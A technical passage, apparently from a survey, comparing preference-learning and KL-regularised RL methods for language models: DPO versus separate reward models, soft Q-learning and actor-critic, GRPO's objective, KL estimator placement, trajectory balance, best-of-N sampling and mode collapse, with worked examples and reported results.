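Next, Swamy and colleagues made the policy simpler by asking for two-word summaries. These take so little planning that the soft-optimal policy is hardly more complex than the reward. A round of online training after offline DPO now gained only about 1 point.

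Finally, they made the reward more complicated by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary follows the wording of one written by a person. To score summaries correctly, a reward model would in effect have to memorise the human-written summary for each post, and a policy that had memorised that summary could just write it out. Online training gave no improvement, but a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy could still improve.

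These two null results are the best evidence for the proposal, because it predicted them, but they are less decisive than they look. A reward model without access to the human-written summary is bound to predict ROUGE-L poorly, and a poor reward model would be useless under any of the explanations. The two-word task also differed in that GPT-4o both wrote and compared the summaries.

### Token-level cues

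A rival explanation comes from Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, who compare DPO's implicit rewards with those of separate reward models. They argue that a policy can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them. Suppose that an implicit reward scores every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by at least $\delta$. They prove that this is possible even if

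$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x) \le \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x)\,e^{\delta/\beta}$$

With a margin of $3\beta$, a model that used to give a correct answer once in a billion attempts could recognise every correct answer and still give one at most 20 times in a billion.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, trained through its implicit reward, distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new examples, but it generated no correct routes when used as a policy. A separate reward model's accuracy was 98.0%.

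This refutes the simple argument that DPO's judgements suffer because it must also learn to generate. It less clearly refutes Swamy and colleagues' claim, which is about the soft-optimal policy. When correct answers are extremely rare under the reference, that policy hardly ever produces them either. The soft value is then nearly the same after most partial answers, so the policy has little to learn beyond the reward. Summaries differ because good ones are common and early words affect how good the rest can be.

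Razin and colleagues attribute this to the implicit reward's dependence on particular words. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward is a sum of token log-probabilities, and the probabilities of the possible next tokens must add up to one. Making "yes" more likely as a first word can therefore make "certainly" less likely, even though the two words mean the same thing here.

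In a controlled test, separate and implicit reward models were trained to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, then tested on reworded answers. The separate models were still right every time, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%, far worse than guessing. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, the averages over six models were as follows.

| Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
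|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Answers reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row is a problem for any claim that separate reward models always generalise better. Razin and colleagues leave it unexplained.

They accept that the relative difficulty of generating and judging may still affect how good the trained policies are, and deny only that it explains the accuracy of the rewards. But Swamy and colleagues count that accuracy among their evidence, so the reply weakens their case.

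The two accounts make different predictions about very short answers. Razin and colleagues prove that, if the internal representations stay fixed, an implicit reward trained on one-token answers does no better than chance on tokens it has not seen, while a separate reward model can still succeed. Swamy and colleagues predict little or no gap between the two, and their experiment with two-word answers found almost none. However, the experiment used tens of thousands of training examples, so few of the words would have been new, and it does not settle the question.

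### When the policy class is too small

The equivalence theorems assume that the reward and policy classes match. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when they do not. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the comparison depends on what each network can express:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
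|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can win; they tie if the classes match |

They tested these cases with GPT-2 Large, using an existing reward model as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, two-stage training with the true reward did better than DPO. When they trained only the last part of the reward model, DPO did better. A developer with a weak reward model may therefore get better results by skipping it and using DPO.

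Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show how badly DPO can go wrong when the policy class is too small. It finds the expressible implicit reward that best predicts the comparisons, so the answer depends on which pairs people happened to compare. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter $\theta$:

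$$\pi_\theta = \frac{1}{e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}+1}\left(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1\right)$$

The reference has $\theta = 0$, so it gives each response a probability of one third. Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first is better by 1, and DPO matches this gap by setting $\theta = 1/\beta$. At $\beta = 10$ the probabilities become 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. The second response, which is the best, is now the least likely, and the expected reward has fallen from 2 to 1.97. Two-stage training with the correct reward instead moves $\theta$ to about −0.05, which raises the probability of the best response to 0.35 and the expected reward to 2.02.

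Gopalan and colleagues propose a version of DPO called AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the implicit reward so that the reward can fit the comparisons without forcing the policy to change with it. AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than ordinary DPO did.

In this example the data are unlimited and have no errors beyond those in the Bradley–Terry model, so more comparisons of the same kind would not help. Swamy and colleagues, by contrast, expect the gap to disappear with enough data, because the comparisons would eventually determine the right policy everywhere. Their results don't show whether it would. The gap stayed constant as the dataset grew, which would happen if the policy class were too small, but also if the dataset were still far too small.

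Shi and colleagues also formalize the idea that rewards are simpler, proving a limited-data result for one artificial task. The model writes two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. The first token's soft Q-value also includes the soft value of what follows, which can depend on all $d$. With $n$ comparisons, the error of the best reward model shrinks in proportion to $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error cannot shrink faster than $d/n$. If 10 out of 1,000 features matter, these bounds differ by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants.

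The advantage requires an estimator that searches over which features matter, and this search quickly becomes infeasible. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical estimator, with an error of at most about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. But their lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and in that range the practical estimator's guarantee is no better than $d/n$. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, though, separate reward models predicted preferences better than DPO when data were scarce.

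If limited policies are to blame, larger networks should narrow the gap. *Aletheia* (2026) reports this pattern for models trained to judge computer code. When the models had to choose the best of several programs, online training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, beat DPO by 23.27 points with 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.65 points with 14 billion. But the smallest DPO models often produced unparseable verdicts and did worse than random guessing, so a breakdown in training explains part of the gap at that size. The online runs also differed in algorithm as well as data, a confound that Swamy and colleagues had avoided by using DPO for both online and offline training.

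## Training methods that aim at the target distribution

Since $Z(x)$ sums over every completion, nobody can compute the target directly, so practical methods work from samples. Value-based methods learn the soft values one step at a time, while policy-gradient methods follow the gradient of the regularised objective. Log-ratio methods push the ratio of policy to reference towards its value at the target. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and select among its samples. In the formulas below, $\beta$ still divides the reward, although several of the papers use the letter for the inverse of this number.

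### Value backups

The soft Bellman equations become an algorithm if we treat them as instructions for correcting a table of guesses. Soft Q-iteration starts from any bounded values and repeatedly applies

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) \leftarrow \beta\log\sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$$

to every state and action. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, prove that with a discount this converges to the correct soft values. Text of limited length needs no discount, because each sweep corrects the values one token further from the end. Take the four completions with an entropy bonus, $\beta = 1$ and a table of zeros. After one sweep the second-token values are right, but the policy still picks its first token at random. The second sweep gives the first tokens their values of $\ln 8$ and $\ln 2$,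 and the policy matches the target.

No table can hold every partial text, so soft Q-learning uses a network $Q_\theta$. It takes in single steps (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

$$\tfrac12\Big(r(s,a) + \gamma V_{\bar\theta}(s') - Q_\theta(s,a)\Big)^2$$

where $V_{\bar\theta}$ comes from an older copy of the network, so that the network isn't chasing its own latest changes. The steps can come from any policy that tries everything, which lets training reuse old data. If the error is zero for every state and action, the network has the correct soft Q-values, but the convergence proof covers only the table. Haarnoja and colleagues worked with simulated robots, whose actions are continuous, so they also had to train a second network to draw actions. A language model avoids that difficulty because it can sum over its vocabulary. Its problem is that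 the reward comes at the end, and one-step updates carry news of it back only one token at a time.

Soft actor-critic trains a policy (the actor) alongside the Q-network (the critic). The critic estimates the soft Q-values of the current policy rather than the optimal one, using the same update for $Q$ but with

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a) - \beta\log\pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The actor then moves, in each state, to the closest distribution it can express to the softmax of those values:

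$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(\cdot \mid s) = \arg\min_{\pi'\in\Pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\,\Big\|\,\frac{\exp(Q^\pi(s,\cdot)/\beta)}{Z(s)}\right)$$

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) includes a proof that alternating these two steps converges to the best policy in $\Pi$. The proof requires a table of values and a policy that can change in one state without changing in others. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, and the practical algorithm instead takes gradient steps on both networks in turn.

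The same paper introduces a version that tunes the temperature $\beta$ automatically. The user chooses a minimum average entropy, and $\beta$ rises when the policy's entropy is below this minimum and falls when it is above it. The target distribution therefore changes during training, and its final temperature is learned rather than set by the user.

### Tasks that need precise actions

Even a perfect optimiser can produce a bad policy if the entropy bonus is too large. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, give an example in which an agent chooses two numbers in turn, each between −1 and 1. If the first is negative, the agent reaches a good state, where a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1 and any other number earns −20. If the first is positive, the agent reaches a bad state, where every second number earns −1.

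With continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum in the soft value. At $\beta = 1$, ignoring a slight discount in the original,

$$V(\text{good}) = \ln(0.2e + 1.8e^{-20}) \approx -0.61, \qquad V(\text{bad}) = \ln(2e^{-1}) \approx -0.31$$

The bad state has the higher soft value because the agent can act completely at random there without losing anything more. The soft-optimal policy therefore goes to the bad state 58% of the time. The same counting effect earlier let ten poor completions outweigh one good one. In Zhang and colleagues' test, soft actor-critic centred its choices on the bad half of the range and PPO on the good half. More training would not have helped soft actor-critic, but a lower temperature would have, since the good state has the higher soft value once $\beta$ is below about 0.87.

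Zhang and colleagues also prove that one can add traps of this kind to any decision problem with continuous actions. These traps leave the ordinary optimal policy unchanged but can make the soft-optimal policy as bad as the worst policy in the original problem.

Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in tasks that weren't designed to cause it. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, all of which have moments when only a narrow range of actions avoids failure. It did better on three other tasks, where wide exploration helped it escape poor solutions. The two algorithms differ in many ways besides entropy, so these comparisons are less informative than a further test in which Zhang and colleagues modified soft actor-critic to use ordinary Q-values wherever the soft ones differed greatly from them.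 The modified version did better than the original on both the vehicle and the quadrotor.

### The regularised policy gradient

Most RLHF methods adjust the policy directly. They take in prompts, completions sampled from the policy, and scores. For one prompt, let the net reward of a completion be its score minus its share of the KL penalty:

$$\tilde r(y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

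The objective is the average net reward, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\tilde r(y)$. Both factors depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \tilde r(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Since $\pi\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi$, the last sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so it vanishes. For the same reason, we can subtract any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the completion:

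$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(\tilde r(y) - b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Training makes completions with above-average net reward more likely and the rest less likely. In the example with a reference policy, suppose training has overshot and the policy writes AA 70% of the time and each of the other three completions 10% of the time. AA still has the highest score, but its net reward is 0.069, below the average of 0.404, so the next update makes it less likely.

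If each completion has its own adjustable logit, the derivative of the objective with respect to that logit is $\pi(y)$ times the net reward $\tilde r(y)$ minus its average, or $\pi(y)\,(\tilde r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r])$. These derivatives are all zero only when every completion has the same net reward, which happens only at the target. Training with exact gradients can therefore converge only to the target. A network that shares parameters between completions may also converge elsewhere.

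*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that estimates uncertain rewards optimistically. Its total shortfall from the optimum grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The shortfall in each round is $\beta$ times the reverse KL divergence to the target, so the average divergence shrinks towards zero.

### REINFORCE and PPO

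REINFORCE applies the gradient formula directly to sampled completions. Its updates are right on average but noisy, and a good baseline reduces the noise. The leave-one-out version, RLOO, samples $k$ completions per prompt and gives each one a baseline equal to the average net reward of the other $k-1$.

PPO treats each token as an action and trains a critic to predict the reward still to come. It also takes several gradient steps on each batch, so the policy drifts away from the one that wrote the completions. To limit the drift, PPO maximises

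$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the token turned out than the critic expected. The clip removes any incentive to change a token's probability by more than a factor of $1 \pm \epsilon$ per batch. Clipping slows training without changing the target distribution, because $\rho_t = 1$ once the policy stops changing. However, errors in the critic can bias the gradient.

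*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLHF doesn't need PPO's complexity. PPO usually keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference, the critic and the reward model. Its safeguards suit policies that start from random parameters, whereas a fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. In the paper's experiments, PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and relying less on the critic's predictions gave higher rewards. A simpler policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO beat PPO and DPO on every combination of model and dataset tested.

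### Where the KL term goes

In the derivation the log-ratio is part of the reward, a fixed number that multiplies the gradient. Many training programs instead add a KL estimate to the loss and differentiate it. They also choose between two estimates, computed token by token:

$$\mathrm{K1} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}, \qquad \mathrm{K3} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

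Both estimates equal the KL divergence on average over the policy's own samples. However, training uses the gradient, which can be wrong even when the estimate is correct on average. K3 therefore isn't necessarily the better choice, even though it is never negative and usually varies less.

Suppose the reference gives two tokens equal probability and the policy has drifted to 90–10. K1 is 0.588 for the common token and −1.609 for the rare one, while K3 is 0.143 and 2.391. Both average 0.368 under the policy, which is the true divergence. When we subtract K1 from the reward, the common token's reward falls and the rare one's rises, which pulls the policy back towards the reference. Subtracting K3 penalises the rare token much more than the common one, so the policy drifts further.

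Adding K1 to the loss has no effect on average, since its gradient is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero. K3's average gradient in the loss is the gradient of the token-level KL divergence from the reference to the policy. This restrains the policy, but it is a different penalty from the one in the objective.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems, with rewards from an automatic checker.

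| Estimate and place | Average effect of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The intended KL penalty | Stable, best results |
| K1 in the loss | None | Unstable in some runs |
| K3 in the reward | Can push away from the reference | Partial or total collapse |
| K3 in the loss | KL from reference to policy, at each token | Stable |

At $\beta = 0.05$, using K1 in the reward instead of K3 in the loss raised Qwen's scores by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. When Shah and colleagues trained on completions from much older versions of the policy, none of the four gradients was exact, but the two stable combinations stayed stable, while runs with no KL term became unstable.

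### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, drops the critic. It samples a group of completions for each prompt and uses the standardised score as the advantage of every token in a completion:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The original version keeps PPO's clip and adds K3 to the loss. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that its stationary policies, where training stops changing the policy, do not follow the exponential formula. For large groups and penalties on whole completions, setting the gradient to zero gives

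$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1 - A(y)/\beta}$$

where the policy's own scores determine the mean and standard deviation in $A(y)$. With a pass/fail reward and a reference that passes 10% of the time, this policy passes 59% of the time at $\beta = 1$, compared with 23% under the exponential target. At $\beta = 0.04$, the default in one popular library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote, it fails about once in 800 attempts. The exponential target would fail about once in eight billion.

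The division by the standard deviation matters as much as the penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for pass/fail rewards, this division makes GRPO maximise $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the pass rate $p$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a small improvement in a prompt's pass rate counts about five times as much at 1% as at 50%.

Vojnovic and Yun recover the usual target by using the intended KL penalty and subtracting the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Changing only the penalty gives an exponential formula whose temperature is $\beta$ times the standard deviation of the policy's own rewards. That temperature falls as the policy becomes more certain of passing, and they give an example where the formula has more than one solution.

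Yao and colleagues identify a further problem with putting the penalty in the loss. An early token can lead to text where the policy and the reference diverge strongly, but a penalty in the loss accounts only for the divergence at that token. The correct gradient also includes the log-ratios of all later tokens. Their method, FRPO, therefore standardises the rewards and then subtracts, for each token, $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards. When they put the penalty in the reward before standardising, training collapsed for all three models they tried. Shah and colleagues did not see this collapse with K1 in the reward, but in their main experiments they used RLOO, which does not divide by a standard deviation.

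The benefit depended on the model. The table shows the percentage of problems from the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics contest, that each model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without KL | 16.8 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| GRPO with KL in the loss | 18.3 | 50.9 | 22.0 |
| FRPO | 20.3 | 42.2 | 45.2 |

Training methods without a KL term or an entropy bonus have no exponentiated-reward target. When many policies tie for the highest expected reward, as with pass/fail scores, which one training approaches depends on the starting model, the optimiser and when the developer stops training. The trained policy may still resemble the reference policy, even without a penalty for diverging from it.

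### Log-ratio matching

At the target every completion has the same net reward, $\beta\log Z(x)$. Log-ratio methods turn this condition into a loss. Trajectory balance, from the GFlowNet literature, introduces a trainable estimate $Z_\phi(x)$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TB}} = \left(\log Z_\phi(x) + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

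If the loss is zero for every completion, then $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z_\phi$. Since the probabilities add up to one, $Z_\phi$ must equal $Z$, so the policy is the target. The training completions can come from any source that gives every completion a nonzero probability. Zero loss on a limited sample doesn't guarantee that the policy is the target, because the policy could still assign the wrong probabilities to completions outside the sample.

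Path consistency learning applies the same idea to any stretch of a trajectory, with soft values at both ends:

$$\left(V_\phi(s_i) - V_\phi(s_j) - \sum_{t=i}^{j-1}\left[r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\right]\right)^2$$

For a whole completion, $V_\phi(s_i)$ is $\beta\log Z_\phi$ and $V_\phi(s_j)$ is zero, which gives the trajectory balance loss multiplied by $\beta^2$. Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, describes the equivalence between the two methods and a similar one between soft Q-learning and the single-step GFlowNet loss.

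When the completions come from the current policy, trajectory balance is also closely related to the policy gradient. Differentiating the squared error with respect to $\theta$ and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TB}}] = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(\tilde r(y) - \beta\log Z_\phi(x))\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the regularised policy gradient with $\beta\log Z_\phi$ as the baseline. A bad estimate of $Z$ therefore adds noise to the updates but doesn't change their average direction.

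In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied trajectory balance to long reasoning traces, with a small network for $Z_\phi$. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 48.4% with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. At 7 billion parameters, the averages were 35.6%, 32.0% and 32.5%. PPO did better than FlowRL on two of the six benchmarks at the larger size. The baselines followed standard recipes, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the squared loss from the effect of the choice of target.

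FlowRL also departs from trajectory balance in a way that changes its target. To keep gradients from exploding on long texts, it divides the log-ratio by the completion's length $|y|$. The loss is then zero when

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(|y|\left[\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z_\phi(x)\right]\right)$$

If all completions have the same length, this is an exponential target with temperature $\beta/|y|$. FlowRL's setting corresponds to $\beta = 1/15$, so for 1,000-token completions the effective temperature is $1/15{,}000$. FlowRL also standardises the rewards within each group, so the temperature varies between prompts too.

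In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the network for $Z$ contributed nothing useful. Replacing its output with random numbers left the 7-billion-parameter model's average about the same, at 36.2%. One would expect this if $\log Z_\phi$ acts only as a baseline. The network also made training unstable, with gradient norms above a million on 55 of 421 steps.

Their method, GFlowRL, replaces the network with an average over the group of completions already sampled for each prompt:

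$$\log Z(x) \approx \frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G\left(\frac{r(x,y_i)}{\beta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)$$

GFlowRL also clips unusually large errors. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose to 40.9%, or 37.0% without the clipping. GFlowRL also worked on mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 235 billion parameters, where it beat GRPO by 2.5 points and 1 point respectively. FlowRL failed to converge on both models.

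Liu and colleagues show that the exponential target is the fixed point of their loss without length normalisation, but they don't claim that training must reach it. In practice they keep the normalisation, which they call a mild approximation when completions have similar lengths. In that case it preserves the exponential form but divides the temperature by the length.

In *TMPO*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train an image generator without estimating the partition function $Z$. They generate 27 images per prompt and compare the policy's probabilities, normalised within that group, with a softmax of the rewards, so $Z$ cancels from both. They report 9.1% more diversity than earlier methods and attribute it to a loss that penalises the policy for missing any kind of high-reward image. However, their proof weights the samples by the softmax of the rewards, while the training loss weights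 them equally. The loss is also computed only on images the policy generates, so it cannot account for kinds of image the policy never produces.

### Sampling without retraining

A developer can also approximate the target distribution by sampling completions from the reference policy and choosing among them. This leaves the model unchanged, but every answer requires extra computation.

Importance resampling draws $N$ completions from the reference, gives each the weight $\exp(r/\beta)$, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. As $N$ grows, the chosen completion's distribution approaches the target. The number of samples needed depends on how far the target is from the reference. If scores under the reference are normal with standard deviation 1, scores under the target have the same distribution shifted up by $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ a modest number of samples is enough.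 At $\beta = 0.05$ the typical completion under the target scores 20 standard deviations above the reference's average, and no practical number of samples would include one.

If the highest possible reward $r_{\max}$ is known, rejection sampling is exact. It draws completions one at a time and accepts each with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$. In the four-completion example with a reference, the average number of draws needed is 3.4 at $\beta = 1$ and approaches 8 as $\beta$ falls to zero. For a real language model at a low temperature, the number of draws may be far too large to be practical.

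Best-of-$N$ keeps the completion with the highest score. It is simple and popular, and it costs $N$ generations and $N$ scores per answer. But it uses only the order of the scores and ignores the gaps between them. If there are no ties and each completion is individually rare, then

$$p_N(y \mid x) \approx N\,u(y)^{N-1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $u(y)$ is the fraction of the reference's completions that score no higher than $y$. Best-of-$N$ therefore has an exponential target of its own, with $\log u$ as the reward and a temperature of $1/(N-1)$. No completion can become more than $N$ times as likely as under the reference, and the KL divergence from the reference is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.84 for $N = 16$.

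The example shows the difference from the usual target:

| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Exponential target, $\beta = 1$ | 0.429 | 0.143 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Best of 4, ties broken at random | 0.414 | 0.270 | 0.158 | 0.158 |

AA gets almost the same probability either way, but best-of-4 gives AB nearly twice as much because AB outranks three quarters of the reference's completions. Lowering AB's reward from $\ln 2$ to 0.001 would not change its best-of-4 probability.

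With pass/fail rewards, best-of-$N$ matches an exponential target on each prompt, but the target's temperature $\beta$ varies with how often the reference policy passes that prompt. For $N = 16$, $\beta$ is 0.27 when the reference policy passes 10% of the time and 0.09 when it passes half the time.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on its own best-of-$k$ samples, a method called RAFT, to avoid generating extra samples at inference time. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO consistently outperformed RAFT, and noted that the model learns nothing from the samples RAFT discards.

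Twisted sequential Monte Carlo evaluates completions while they are still being generated, whereas the methods above evaluate only finished ones. It extends $N$ partial texts in parallel and uses a "twist" function $\psi(s)$ to estimate how promising each one is. After each token, or every few tokens, it weights each text by the ratio of its new twist value to its previous one, then resamples, copying promising texts and dropping poor ones. For a finished completion, $\psi$ must equal $\exp(r/\beta)$.

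The ideal twist is $\exp(V(s)/\beta)$, which in the example is 4 after a first A and 1 after a first B. If two of eight partial texts start with A and six start with B, the total weights are 8 for A and 6 for B. Each resampled text then starts with A with probability $8/14 \approx 0.571$, as the target requires.

With enough partial texts, the method approaches the target distribution for any positive twist function, because the intermediate twist values cancel along each text. But a poor twist can discard texts that would have ended well, which can make the number of partial texts needed enormous. A developer has to run $N$ generations in parallel, evaluate the twist at each resampling step, and usually train a network to estimate the twist. That network has to learn soft values, which soft Q-learning also estimates.

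## Why trained models depart from the target

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model more accurate but less varied. Researchers usually detect this by comparing pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, with pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose model A solves each of two problems half the time, while model B always solves one and never solves the other. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but model A's pass@16 is almost 100% and model B's is still 50%.

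In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report a typical case. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO to write database queries. The model's accuracy when it always picked the most likely token rose from 42.4% to 58.5%, but its pass@16 fell from 75.0% to 67.7%.

The target may be narrow, so that even perfect training would produce little variety. The policy may also fail to match a varied target, because the network cannot express it or because training does not reach it. If the reward is wrong, a policy can match the target and still give bad answers.

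### Narrow targets

Common training settings specify a target with little variety, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, published at ICLR 2026). By the odds formula, two answers with equal rewards keep their reference odds at every $\beta$. If the reference makes one correct proof 100 times as likely as another, so does the target. Lowering $\beta$ makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change the ratio between the two proofs.

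When rewards differ, a low $\beta$ turns even a small gap into a very large probability ratio. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher is $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, times as likely as one with the same reference probability. In one of their simulations, the two best options had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference made the first 6.7 times as likely as the second. By the formula, the target favours the first option above $\beta = 0.132$ and the second below it. The trained policy switched from the first to the second as $\beta$ fell from 0.15 to 0.10. At $\beta = 0.01$, the target makes the second option about ten billion times as likely as the first.

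In another experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the runs ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model preferred. Because both numbers earn the same reward, the target keeps the original model's ratio of 2s to 1s. This explains the preference for 1, but not why 2 disappeared from most runs or why a few runs settled on 2. Training itself must have removed some of the variety.

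### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to widen the target by changing the reward, a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, it takes the completions that score at least some threshold $\tau$ and picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor $z$. Every completion $y$ above the threshold then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

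Completions below the threshold keep their original reward. The weight of a good completion in the target becomes

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(\bar r(y)/\beta) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\exp(r(z)/\beta)$$

which doesn't depend on $y$, so all good completions are equally likely. For the two proofs, the rarer one needs a bonus of $\beta\ln 100 = 4.6\beta$, only 0.046 at $\beta = 0.01$.

In the test with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced the two numbers almost equally often and were just as accurate. The gains were smaller on realistic tasks. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with one reward model, tested it with another, and counted how many meaningfully different answers it gave to each prompt.

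| Training | Score, training reward model | Score, separate reward model | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.166 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.317 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.280 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.451 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.604 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the separate score and 0.25 for the count, so only the last row clearly improves on RLOO. Every method, including MARA, scored below the original model on a measure of diversity in meaning. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found about 4% more molecules that met the lower of two score thresholds than the standard algorithm did, but they did not belong to more structural families.

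MARA has a drawback that these tests may not reveal. For a good completion, the bonus cancels the reference's part of the KL penalty and leaves a plain entropy bonus. If a checker looks only at the final answer, garbled reasoning that reaches the correct answer has the same weight as a clear argument, and there are far more ways to write garbled text. Training uses only completions that the policy samples, which limits the damage in practice.

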